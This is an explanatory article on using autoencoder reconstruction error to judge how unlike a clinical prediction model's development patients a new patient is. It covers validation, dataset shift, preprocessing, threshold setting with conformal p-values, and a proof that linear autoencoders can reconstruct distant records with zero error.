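# Autoencoder reconstruction error as a measure of how far a patient differs from a clinical model's development data

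## Why a prediction model meets patients unlike those it was built on

A clinical prediction model is a formula or algorithm that turns facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure or a previous diagnosis, into an estimate of risk. A diagnostic model estimates the chance that the patient has a disease now. A prognostic model estimates the chance of a later event, such as death within 30 days of an operation. Many of these models use tabular data, with one row per patient and one column per predictor, rather than images or free text. PREDICT, for example, estimates the five-year survival of women with early breast cancer. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 400 models for diagnosing chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and more than 600 prognostic models for covid-19, and notes that very few models reach routine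 practice.

Researchers fit a prediction model to the records of one group of patients, the development data. Clinicians may then use it on a different group, at another hospital, in another country, or at the same hospital ten years later. The model returns a risk whether or not the development data included anyone similar, so researchers also want a measure of how unfamiliar the patient is. One option is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress a record into a few numbers and rebuild it. If the rebuilt record differs greatly from the original, the patient is considered unlike the development population.

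Populations differ for ordinary reasons, which *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) groups under patients, measurements and time. In one study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, mean age ranged from 43 to 56 across the nine largest, and 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, against 10% elsewhere. In another study, the share of patients who reported hormonal therapy ranged from roughly 0 to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because the clinicians disagreed about what counted. Populations can also change over time, either slowly as they age or within weeks. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the share of patients who set off a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before each health system's first covid-19 case to 21% three weeks after it,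 while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%.

### Internal and external validation

Researchers validate a model by comparing its predictions with known outcomes. Internal validation uses patients from the same source as the development data to test whether the model's performance holds up in new patients of the same kind. The researchers either set some records aside or refit the model many times on resampled versions of the data and average the results. External validation tests whether the performance carries over to patients of another kind, using data from a later period (temporal validation) or from other hospitals or regions (geographic validation).

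The usual measure of a prediction model's performance is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which many medical papers call the c-statistic. Suppose four patients have predicted risks of death of 30%, 20%, 10% and 5%, and those at 30% and 10% die. There are four ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived, and in three of them the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. The AUROC is therefore 3/4, written as 0.75 or 75%. Random guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the predicted risks, so halving every risk would not change it. Whether one in ten patients with a predicted risk of 10% actually die is a separate property, called calibration.

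A model tested on the records it was fitted to will look better than it is. Collins and colleagues show this with data from a trial of 20,207 trauma patients. When they fitted a model for death in hospital to small samples of the trial and tested it on those same samples, its AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. When they fitted it to the whole trial, its AUROC was 0.815. Internal validation corrects for this bias, but it can't show how the model will perform at another hospital, and most researchers don't test that. Alpers and Westphal (2026), in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*, searched titles and abstracts by keyword and found an external validation in 604 of the 4,354 prediction-model publications of 2025, or 13.9%.

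*External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies that used machine learning to predict deterioration in intensive care patients from routine records. Only 84 (14.7%) tested the model at a geographically separate hospital. In those 84, the AUROC was on average 0.037 lower in external data than in internal validation (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). The AUROC fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of the results, and by as much as 0.391, but rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%.

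The review's average of 0.037 has two limitations. It rests heavily on two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, which supplied data to 83.3% of the validated studies. The AUROC can also understate how much a model's performance has worsened. Rockenschaub and colleagues cite a 2019 sepsis prediction challenge in which the AUROC dropped only mildly at a new hospital, but on a measure that rewarded timely warnings, the models scored worse than making no predictions.

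### One figure, two causes

Some models in that review surprisingly did better on new patients than on those they were built on. Rockenschaub and colleagues take these gains as a sign that the two groups differed in case mix, the make-up of a population in age, severity, diagnoses and other predictors. If differences in case mix can raise the AUROC, they can also lower it, so a fall at a new hospital need not mean that anything is wrong with the model.

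When patients are much alike, their predicted risks bunch together, and ranking them gets harder even for a model with exactly the right formula. Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, separated this effect from that of a wrong coefficient in a simulation with a single predictor. In the development population, the predictor had a standard deviation of 1 and a coefficient of 3, and the model's AUROC was 0.92. When they reduced the standard deviation to 0.75 and kept the true coefficient at 3, the AUROC fell to 0.88, even though the model was still correct. In another run, they increased the standard deviation to 1.5 and weakened the true coefficient to 2, which made the model wrong. The AUROC stayed at 0.92 because the wider spread of patients masked the error. A correct model would have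 reached 0.96 in that population.

In real data too, a model can have similar AUROCs in two studies for different reasons. Nieboer and colleagues built a model of six-month mortality after traumatic brain injury on one trial, where its AUROC was 0.71, and tested it on 14 other studies, where the AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.85. To find the AUROC a correct model would have had in each study, they simulated an outcome for every patient using the predicted risk as the probability, then computed the AUROC on the simulated outcomes. Two of the studies, SLIN and HIT II, had observed AUROCs of 0.68 and 0.69. The simulated AUROC for SLIN was 0.69, so the model did about as well as a correct model would have in those patients. For HIT II it was 0.77, and the model fell short because its coefficients did not fit.

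Case mix can account for part of a model's fall in performance on external data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a validation of 104 cardiovascular models whose median AUROC dropped from 0.76 in development to 0.64 in external data. Adjusting for patient characteristics raised it to 0.68, so more uniform patients accounted for about a third of the loss. The external data came from clinical trials, which tend to select similar people, so that fraction probably doesn't carry over to ordinary hospitals. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Rethinking external validation for the target population*. They propose splitting the external patients by their similarity to the development data before measuring performance, and they try this on Dutch heart valve patients.

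### Covariate shift and concept drift

Covariate shift is a change in p(x), the distribution of patients' predictors x. Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), the probability of the outcome y for a patient with given predictors. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) defines case-mix shift as a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays fixed.

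*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) illustrates covariate shift by comparing a general practice with a specialist hospital. The hospital sees many more patients with several risk factors for heart disease. But two patients with the same risk factors may well face the same risk in either setting, provided the model includes enough of those factors.

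EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, is an example of concept drift. Van Calster and colleagues report its performance over 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the predicted risk had risen to 7.6% because surgeons were operating on older and sicker people, but deaths had fallen to 2.8%. So p(x) had shifted towards higher-risk patients, while p(y|x) had fallen. A patient with the same recorded predictors was less likely to die than ten years before, plausibly because anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports the same pattern within a single age band. Among patients aged 70 to 79, the mean EuroSCORE rose from 7.9 to 10.6 over 15 years while mortality fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

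The relation can also differ between places. *External validation of EuroSCORE II, additive EuroSCORE, and the STS predicted risk* reports on 1,486 patients at a Latin American centre 2,600 metres above sea level. EuroSCORE II, a later version of the score, predicted a death rate of 3.1%, but the actual rate was 7.9%. The cause could be the care or something about the patients that the score does not record, and the tabulated data would look the same in either case.

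Van Amsterdam offers a way to tell these kinds of change apart for prognostic models, where the predictors are mostly causes of the outcome. If only p(x) changes, the AUROC usually changes too, but a well-calibrated model stays well calibrated because calibration depends on p(y|x) alone. For prognostic models, poor calibration at a new site is therefore more worrying than a change in AUROC. The reverse applies to diagnostic models, which infer a disease from its effects. EuroSCORE's results fit the prognostic pattern. Its AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no steady decline, while its predicted risks became less and less accurate.

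In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on visits to an emergency department in Western Australia from 2016 and 2017, then ran it unchanged on visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC averaged 0.875 in the later period, against 0.860 in training. But the average calibration error roughly quadrupled, from 0.012 to 0.047, and the forecast of beds needed went from nearly exact to more than seven beds out per day. Williams and colleagues attribute this to covariate drift. By van Amsterdam's reasoning, a change in who arrives should not worsen the calibration of a well-calibrated model, which suggests that admission practice changed too. But no real model is perfectly calibrated for all patients, and a shift towards patients for whom it was always slightly off would produce the same result.

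A similarity score uses only the predictors x, not the outcome y. It can therefore detect covariate shift, but if the same kinds of patients keep arriving and their risk of the outcome changes, they will still score as similar to the development patients.

### Near and far

Machine-learning researchers call a patient out-of-distribution, or OOD, if the record comes from a distribution other than that of the development data. In practice, they apply the label to anyone whose score exceeds a chosen threshold. Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023), in *Unmasking the Chameleons*, distinguish two degrees. A near-OOD group overlaps heavily with the development data. They construct such groups by dividing one database, for instance by training on patients over 70 and treating the younger ones as unfamiliar. A far-OOD group is clearly separate from the development data. To construct one, they use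 MIMIC-IV (the current version of MIMIC) as the development data and take the OOD patients from another database, eICU, or the reverse. Far-OOD patients are easier to detect, but the near-OOD situation is more common. For example, when a hospital adopts a model from a place with a somewhat older population, many of its patients still resemble patients there.

Researchers also use the AUROC to measure how well a score detects unfamiliar patients. The positives are now the external patients, whatever their outcomes. Suppose two external patients have reconstruction errors of 0.9 and 0.2, and two development patients have errors of 0.5 and 0.4. The external patient has the higher error in two of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 50%, no better than chance. These could be the same four patients for whom the mortality model reached an AUROC of 75% in the earlier example, since neither AUROC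 determines the other.

A detection AUROC near 50% may mean that the score is poor, or that the two groups hardly differ in the recorded variables, leaving little to detect. This ambiguity arises very often in constructed tests that split patients by sex or age.

### Why score each patient

Hospitals can also check for shift by comparing whole datasets. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) did so in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, with 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They used a two-sample test, which assesses whether a batch of old records and a batch of new ones could come from the same distribution. The test found shifts between academic and community hospitals, and after changes in how often one hospital ordered certain blood tests. It found no shift for the covid-19 pandemic as a whole, but it did find one in April 2020, during the first wave, when the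 researchers moved a 14-day window along the calendar. Subasri and colleagues use the test to trigger retraining of a model, which is sensible, but it can't tell a doctor whether an individual patient differs from the development data.

With a score for each patient, evaluators can check whether the model does as well on external patients who resemble the development data as it did in internal validation. If it doesn't, unfamiliar patients can't be the explanation, and either the model is at fault or p(y|x) has changed. Evaluators can also measure how quickly errors grow as patients become less familiar, and decide for which patients the hospital should withhold the prediction. A membership model, a classifier trained to tell development patients from external ones, can also score individuals, but it needs both sets of records in one place every time.

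Splitting patients by how closely they resemble the development data can show differences in accuracy that a hospital's overall score doesn't. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between predicted probability and actual outcome, so lower is better, and a hospital's score is the average of its subgroups' scores, weighted by their size. If 80% of a hospital's patients resemble the development data and have a Brier score of 0.03, while the other 20% have 0.08, the hospital's score is 0.04. A second hospital where every subgroup has a score of 0.04 has the same overall score. The first hospital could keep using the model for most of its patients and disregard its predictions for the rest. The second has no subgroup with worse predictions to exclude, so if 0.04 isn't good enough, the model itself has to change.

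## How the score is computed for one patient

Researchers choose a set of features (the columns of the patient table), put them on a common scale and fill in missing values. They then train the autoencoder on development records only and run the new patient's record through it. The score is the reconstruction error, which measures the gap between the original record and the rebuilt one. Patients whose error falls below the threshold count as ID-like, and the rest as OOD. The score does not depend on the patient's outcome, so a hospital can compute it on the day the patient arrives.

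### Choosing and scaling the features

The prediction model's own predictors are a natural choice of input for the autoencoder. The mortality model that Azizmalayeri and colleagues built for Dutch heart valve patients uses 15, including age, two measures of kidney function and whether the patient has chronic lung disease.

Intensive care records take more work to prepare, because monitors and laboratories produce long series of measurements and the autoencoder takes one row of fixed length. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, started with 14 variables, such as heart rate, blood pressure and blood pH, from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care. They divided each series into seven overlapping stretches: the whole series, and its first and last 10%, 25% and 50%. For each stretch they computed the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew and number of measurements,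 which gives 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 features. Zadorozhny, Thoral and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Applications*, kept 56 of the 5,269 features they had from an Amsterdam intensive care unit, 49 of them continuous and 7 categorical.

The researchers then standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Without this step, the score would depend on the units used for each feature. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood, averages about 106 micromoles per litre in the Dutch patients. A reconstruction error of 10 micromoles per litre, which is clinically small, would add 100 to the sum of squares, while getting a yes/no feature completely wrong would add only 1.

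The mean and standard deviation used for standardising have to come from the development data, even when the patient is from another hospital. Suppose a hospital's patients are on average ten years older than the development patients, and it standardises age by its own mean. Its average patient then has a standardised age of 0, just like the average development patient, so the age difference is removed before the record reaches the autoencoder.

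### Filling in missing values

A neural network needs a value for every input, but patient data often have gaps. *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* notes that values can be missing during a model's development, validation and clinical use. In their 2023 benchmark, Azizmalayeri and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping the variables that hospitals record most often and dropping every patient who still had a missing value. That works for a benchmark, but a hospital that did the same would leave some patients without a score.

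The alternative is imputation, which replaces each missing value with an estimate. Ulmer and colleagues used the mean. *A machine learning-based risk prediction model for early preterm birth* used medians from its training set and applied them unchanged to later patients. About 49% of its values for cholesterol and other blood fats were missing. For the Dutch heart valve data, Azizmalayeri and colleagues used MICE (multiple imputation by chained equations), which predicts each incomplete feature from the others. They fitted it only on training data from the development hospitals.

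The usual reason for fitting the imputation only to the development data is to prevent leakage, because the test is no longer independent if the test patients influence the imputation. There is a second reason when computing a similarity score. If evaluators fitted the imputation to the external patients, missing values would be replaced with ones typical of the external hospital, and one patient's score would depend on which other patients were in the batch.

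*Developing clinical prediction models*, a step-by-step guide, describes multiple imputation as the usual recommendation for missing values. It produces several completed versions of the data, which lets analysts see how much their results depend on the imputed values. Single imputation can also perform well, though less consistently. With multiple imputation, an incomplete record has several reconstruction errors, and the evaluator has to combine them into one similarity score, for instance by averaging.

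### The encoder, the decoder and the error

Write a patient's standardised record as x = (x₁, …, xₚ), where p is the number of features. The encoder g turns the record into a latent code z of d numbers, with d smaller than p, and the decoder h turns the code into a rebuilt record x̂:

z = g(x)

x̂ = h(z)

The reconstruction error is the squared difference averaged over the p features:

e(x) = (1/p) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + (x₂ − x̂₂)² + … + (xₚ − x̂ₚ)²]

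In an encoder with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the features, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in the latent code is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs. The decoder has the same structure in reverse.

Training starts with random weights. After the network rebuilds a batch of development records, the training algorithm changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average error. It makes several passes through the whole dataset this way. Ulmer and colleagues allowed at most 10 passes and stopped earlier if the error on a separate validation set had not fallen for three passes. They used 70% of the records for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. To choose the size of the network, they tried 40 random configurations on each database,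 with latent codes of 5, 10, 15 or 20 numbers.

| Study | Database | Features | Hidden layer | Latent code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ulmer and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 588 | 75 units | 15 numbers |
| Ulmer and colleagues | eICU | 588 | 100 units | 15 numbers |
| Zadorozhny and colleagues | Amsterdam UMC | 56 | 75 units | 20 numbers |

These are tiny networks by current standards. The Amsterdam one has about 11,600 adjustable weights, and it scored a patient in 0.0006 seconds.

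An autoencoder can rebuild 588 features from 15 numbers only if the features are related. Mean blood pressure, for example, always lies between the systolic and diastolic values, so the 15 numbers don't need to store all three separately. After training, the autoencoder's weights encode the relations among the development patients' features. The autoencoder rebuilds a new patient's record closely if the features follow the same relations, and usually makes larger errors if they don't, so researchers treat a high error as a sign of an unfamiliar patient.

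### An example with two features

In an invented example, the two features are standardised systolic and diastolic blood pressure, with a correlation of 0.8 among the development patients. A plot of one feature against the other shows the patients in a long cloud around the diagonal. The autoencoder has a one-number code and uses only linear functions. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, recall a result from the 1980s that such an autoencoder, once fully trained, keeps the same directions as principal component analysis, the standard linear method for compressing data. With two positively correlated standardised features, the single direction it keeps is the diagonal. The code is in effect the average of the two values, and the decoder outputs that average for both features.

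| Patient | Code | Rebuilt record | Squared differences | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| (2, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The patient at (1, −1) has the highest error, although each value is ordinary on its own. About a third of patients have a systolic pressure at least one standard deviation from the mean, and about a third have a diastolic pressure that far from it, so checking each pressure separately would not flag this patient. High systolic pressure with low diastolic pressure is an unusual combination, which can occur when the aortic valve leaks. The patient at (2, 1) has a more extreme systolic pressure but a lower error, because both pressures are above the mean.

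In this example the error simplifies to (x₁ − x₂)²/4, so it depends only on the difference between the two features. A patient anywhere on the diagonal, even at (10, 10), would also have an error of 0.

### When the relation is curved

A linear autoencoder can represent only straight-line relations between features, but some clinical features have curved ones. The Dutch heart valve records include age, creatinine and the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), which measures how much blood the kidneys filter per minute. Laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, age and sex. Under the 2021 CKD-EPI formula, which many laboratories use, a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 90 has an eGFR of about 84. Doubling his creatinine to 180 lowers his eGFR by 47 points, to 37, but doubling it again to 360 lowers it by only 21, to 16. eGFR also falls with age, so an 80-year-old man with a creatinine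 of 180 has an eGFR of 32 instead of 37.

Suppose a record gives a 60-year-old man a creatinine of 180 and an eGFR of 84. Each value is plausible alone, but they contradict each other, perhaps because of a typing error or because the results come from different days. A straight line through the patients with creatinines of 90 and 360 predicts an eGFR of about 62 at 180. The contradictory eGFR is 22 points from that line, and the correct eGFR, 37, is 25 points from it. A method based on this line would therefore rate the contradictory record as slightly more typical than the correct one.

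A decoder with a non-linear hidden layer can fit the curve. With a two-number code that carries creatinine and age, it can reconstruct the right eGFR for men like these and give the contradictory record a large error. How well a real autoencoder learns the curve depends on the data and the training. Non-linear relationships between features are common, however. For example, the Amsterdam features include urea, creatinine and their ratio, and no linear method can calculate the ratio exactly from the other two.

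The same sensitivity can raise the score when the patients themselves are no different. If another hospital's laboratory uses an older eGFR formula, its patients will have slightly different eGFR values for the same creatinine and age, and their reconstruction errors will rise. The evaluator can't tell from the score alone whether the patients differ or only the formula does.

### Categorical features

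Squared error suits continuous measurements. For yes/no and other categorical features, many researchers use cross-entropy, which treats the decoder's output as probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the true category. Cross-entropy is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches 0.

The choice can change a patient's score enormously. In the Dutch data, 0.3% of patients were in a critical state before the operation. Suppose the autoencoder has not learned to recognise them and rebuilds this feature as 0.003, its average, for everyone. For a patient who was in a critical state, the contribution to an error averaged over 15 features would be:

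- 0.07 with squared error on the raw 0/1 value;
- 0.39 with cross-entropy;
- 22 with squared error after standardisation, because a "yes" is then 18 standard deviations from the mean.

If the autoencoder does no worse than guessing the mean, the squared error of a standardised feature averages at most about 1 among the development patients. A contribution of 22 would therefore be enough to mark a patient as different, whatever the rest of the record contained. A patient in a critical state arguably is unlike the others, but researchers should decide this deliberately, not as a side effect of rescaling a column.

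Zadorozhny and colleagues list data that mix continuous and categorical features among the unsolved problems, because the two types call for different likelihood functions. Work outside medicine combines them in several ways. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in NSL-KDD Using β-VAE* (2026), on computer network intrusions, adds squared error for continuous features to cross-entropy for the others. *Tab-Shapley* (2025) standardises the continuous features and rescales the categorical ones to lie between 0 and 1, so that their errors are comparable. *Conditional-Independence-Regularized Distributional Autoencoders for Mixed-Type Data* (2026) gives each type its own decoder and loss.

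Some evidence suggests that the loss affects what the network learns as well as how the error adds up. In *Reconstructing Fine-Grained Network Data using Autoencoder Architectures with Domain Knowledge Penalties* (2025), when training combined cross-entropy with squared error, average errors were zero or near zero on features with fewer than ten categories but still high on numerical features. But the data were records of network traffic, and a lower error on familiar records doesn't guarantee a wider gap between familiar and unfamiliar ones.

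The number of columns per variable also affects the score. The Amsterdam table has two columns for sex, so an error in reconstructing sex counts twice. Because the score is an average, a single badly reconstructed value adds less to it when there are more features. A feature that the autoencoder misses by 10 standard deviations adds 1.8 to the error when there are 56 features, but only 0.17 when there are 588. The 588 features of Ulmer and colleagues partly offset this, because each variable fills 42 columns and a truly abnormal heart rate would affect many of them.

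### Imputed values and the score

Imputation can hide the difference that the score is meant to measure. In the example with two blood pressures, a patient at (2, −1) has an error of 2.25. If the second value is missing and the researchers replace it with the mean, the record becomes (2, 0) and the error falls to 1. If they instead predict it from the first value, using the correlation of 0.8, the record becomes (2, 1.6) and the error falls to 0.04. MICE normally adds random variation to its predictions, which would bring the average error to about 0.13. That is still low, because the imputation model and the autoencoder have both learned the same relation from the same kind of patient.

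Filling in the mean can also make a typical patient look unusual. A patient at (2, 2) has an error of 0, but if the second value is missing and the mean replaces it, the error becomes 1. More sophisticated imputation avoids such false alarms but makes incomplete records look typical. In the extreme case of an empty record, mean imputation produces (0, 0), which this autoencoder reconstructs perfectly, so a patient with no recorded data gets the lowest possible error.

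One remedy is to also give the autoencoder the pattern of missing values. Ulmer and colleagues include the number of measurements among their features, and the Amsterdam table has columns for whether staff measured troponin (a marker of heart damage) and cardiac output. The score can then reflect unusual testing, which is useful if doctors order a test because of the patient's condition but unwanted if the other hospital simply orders it more often. A simpler precaution is to report, next to the score, how many of the patient's values were imputed.

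### The size of the latent code

If the code is too small, the autoencoder loses ordinary differences between patients, so familiar records have high errors too. If the code is too large, the network can nearly copy its input. With as many numbers in the code as there are features, it could copy every record exactly, and every patient would have an error of 0. Bouman and Heskes report that researchers disagree about how far this copying explains why autoencoders sometimes rebuild abnormal records well. Some blame copying, while others have shown that a small enough code prevents it. Bouman and Heskes find that abnormal records can have low errors even with such a code.

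No formula gives the right size for the code. Ulmer and colleagues compress 588 features into 15 numbers, a ratio of about 39 to 1. Zadorozhny and colleagues compress 56 into 20, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. The features Ulmer and colleagues use overlap heavily, so the difference in compression is smaller than the ratios suggest. Choosing a size by testing is hard because researchers who build the score usually have only familiar patients. They can check how well the network rebuilds those patients, but a larger code tends to do better on that measure even if it also rebuilds unfamiliar patients better.

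Engineers met this problem earlier in principal component analysis, where the number of components corresponds to the size of the code. In *The effect of the size of the training set*, Ramaker, van Sprang and colleagues (2004) simulated the monitoring of industrial processes and found that using the wrong number of components could seriously distort the false alarm rate. A sensible check is to compute the score with two or three code sizes and see whether the same patients have the highest scores.

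### From error to label

A reconstruction error has no natural unit. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) warns against treating it as a calibrated probability of abnormality, because a flexible autoencoder can sometimes rebuild unfamiliar inputs with low error. An error of 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance that the patient comes from a different population. With the threshold written as λ, the rule for labelling patients is:

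OOD if e(x) ≥ λ, and ID-like if e(x) < λ

Azizmalayeri and colleagues set the threshold λ at the 90th percentile of the development patients' errors, so 90% of those errors fall below it. In the blood pressure example, with normally distributed values, λ is 0.27. The patient at (2, 1) has an error of 0.25, just below λ, and counts as ID-like, while the patient at (1, −1) is OOD. If the correlation between the two pressures were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the development patients would lie closer to the diagonal, λ would be 0.14, and the patient at (2, 1) would also be OOD. The result should depend on the development population in this way, because the same record can be typical of one population and atypical of another.

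The threshold is set so that 10% of the development patients score above it. A new hospital with an identical population would also have about 10% of its patients labelled OOD, so only a larger share suggests a difference. The label is also weak evidence about an individual, since one in ten development patients would receive it too. Azizmalayeri and colleagues acknowledge that there is no clear boundary between similar and dissimilar patients, and that the percentile depends on how strict the user wants to be. At the 95th percentile, the threshold in the example would be 0.38. The right percentile depends partly on the consequences of a false alarm.

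Some researchers instead flag a fixed share of cases, those with the highest errors. *Statistical Inference for Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection after Representation Learning-based Domain Adaptation* (2025) treats the top 5% as anomalies. This suits a search for the most unusual cases in one dataset. But if the rule were applied to each hospital separately, it would label 5% of patients OOD at every hospital, regardless of how closely they resembled the development population.

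### Which records to use for training and for the threshold

Azizmalayeri and colleagues advise training the autoencoder on development records that the prediction model did not use, to avoid bias in the evaluation. Both models do better on their own training records than on new ones, so if they share training records, those patients will tend to have both low reconstruction errors and accurate predictions. An evaluator who included these patients could conclude that predictions get worse as reconstruction error rises, even if the two were unrelated in new patients.

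They suggest, for example, training the autoencoder on the internal test set. In the Dutch study, that is the 20% of patients from the four development hospitals whom the researchers did not use to fit the mortality model, or about 1,600 to 1,800 people depending on which hospital they left out. This is a small sample for a neural network, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues list small samples as a limitation of the method. Another drawback is that the score then measures distance from the development population rather than from the patients on whom the prediction model was fitted. If a rare type of patient is by chance missing from the model's training set but present in the autoencoder's, patients of that type will get a low score even though the model was not fitted on any of them.

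If researchers set the threshold at the 90th percentile of errors on the autoencoder's own training records, it will be too low for new patients, even those from the same hospitals, because training has reduced the errors on those records. Suppose the correct threshold in the example is 0.27 but the training records give 0.20. About 16% of new patients from the development population would then be labelled OOD instead of 10%. An evaluator could easily mistake the extra 6% for a difference between hospitals.

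Researchers nevertheless often set the threshold from the training errors alone. *Early Fault Detection on CMAPSS with Unsupervised LSTM Autoencoders* (2026), a study of engine faults, sets it at the mean of those errors plus a multiple of their standard deviation, such as 2.5. This does little harm if the network has not overfitted, which researchers can check by comparing the errors on training data with those on data that the network has not used. *Towards an anomaly detection pipeline for gravitational waves at the Einstein Telescope* (2025) made this comparison and found that the two distributions agreed well. Patient tables are usually much smaller than collections of simulated detector noise, so such agreement is less certain for them.

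The safer course is to set the threshold on held-out records. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a trained detector does not by itself supply a threshold that limits false positives. They divide the reference data in two, train the detector on one part, and compute scores on the other, the calibration set. For reconstruction errors, where high values are suspicious, their conformal p-value for a new patient is:

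(1 + number of calibration errors at least as large as the patient's) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of calibration records. If 99 of 999 calibration patients have errors at least as large as the new patient's, the p-value is 100/1,000 = 0.10. For a patient from the development population, the chance of a p-value of 0.10 or less is at most 10%. This holds for any detector and any distribution, so a poorly trained autoencoder doesn't break the guarantee. It will just fail to pick out unfamiliar patients.

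The 10% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that the researchers might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that results can stay misleading for as long as an unlucky set is used. With 99 calibration patients, the true rate will usually be between 5% and 17%, and with 999, between 8% and 12%. Bates and colleagues also provide a stricter version whose guarantee holds for most individual calibration sets, but it is somewhat less able to detect outliers.

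In a setup like the Dutch one, a single split can meet both requirements. If the autoencoder is trained on the 20% of the data that the prediction model did not use, the other 80% is new to the autoencoder and can be used to set the threshold. The prediction model was fitted to that 80%, but this does not affect the threshold because the reconstruction error does not involve the model's predictions.

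When there are too few records to set any aside, researchers can use cross-validation. They divide the records into, say, five parts and train five autoencoders, each on four of the parts, so that every record gets an error from a network that was not trained on it. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) presents this as a way to avoid both a dedicated calibration set and dependence on a single random split. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes a variant that keeps all the networks and combines their scores for each new patient. Training several networks takes more computation, but this hardly matters for networks of this size.

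Once the threshold is fixed, another hospital can score its own patients without access to the development records. It needs the means and standard deviations of the development data, the fitted imputation model, the network's weights and the threshold.

### Which features drove the score

The reconstruction error is a sum of squared differences, one for each feature, so an evaluator can find the largest differences to help a doctor understand why a patient is OOD. In the kidney example, the doctor would check the laboratory results if the difference for eGFR was large. Zadorozhny and colleagues consider this breakdown by feature an advantage of autoencoders over detectors that return only a single number. They also recommend reviewing the highest-scoring development patients with clinicians to check whether the features that contribute most to their scores make medical sense.

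The largest difference is not always at the feature that is wrong. The patient at (1, −1) has a squared difference of 1 for each blood pressure, so we can tell that the two conflict but not which of them is unusual. An abnormal value can also distort the code and make the reconstruction of normal values worse. For example, if three correlated features have a one-number code equal to their average, a patient at (3, 0, 0) is rebuilt as (1, 1, 1), with squared differences of 4, 1 and 1. The first feature correctly has the largest difference, but the other two contribute a third of the total even though their values are exactly average.

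To compare different detectors, Zadorozhny and colleagues use SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which estimates how much each feature contributes to a score by comparing results across many combinations of features. SHAP works with any detector, but with the autoencoder it took about 1.8 seconds per patient, about 3,000 times as long as computing the score. They note that SHAP also has difficulty with correlated features, because the importance spreads across them. With either method, a doctor can use the list of features to decide which values to check first, but should not assume that it explains what makes the patient different.

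## What the mathematics shows about distant patients with low error

In the blood pressure example, every patient on the diagonal has a reconstruction error of 0, even a patient far from everyone in the development data. The same problem occurs with more features. Bouman and Heskes prove that every fully trained linear autoencoder perfectly reconstructs some records at any distance from its training data, and they find related failures in non-linear networks. An evaluator would count such a patient as ID-like, although the development data contain nobody similar.

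### The proof for linear autoencoders

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the development patients vary most. Put the first d of these directions into a matrix V with p rows and d columns. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so VᵀV is the identity matrix. If the record x is a row of standardised values, PCA encodes it as xV and rebuilds it as

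x̂ = xVVᵀ

Now take any d numbers c and construct the record a = cVᵀ. Records of this form make up a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions. Rebuilding a gives

aVVᵀ = cVᵀVVᵀ = cVᵀ = a

The rebuilt record equals the original, so the error is 0, and nothing in this step limits the size of c.

The record a can also be far from every development patient. The point of the plane closest to a patient x is xVVᵀ, so by Pythagoras

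(distance from x to a)² = (distance from x to xVVᵀ)² + (distance from xVVᵀ to a)²

The last term grows without limit as a moves outward along the plane. Because there are finitely many development patients, a can be as far from all of them as we choose.

A linear autoencoder encodes with one weight matrix and decodes with another. At the best fit, the encoding matrix is VC, where C is some invertible d × d matrix, and the decoding matrix is C⁻¹Vᵀ. Their product is VCC⁻¹Vᵀ = VVᵀ, so the autoencoder gives every record the same reconstruction as PCA. Adding constants or more linear layers doesn't change this, because the best constants only subtract the mean and add it back, and the matrices of several linear layers multiply out to a single matrix.

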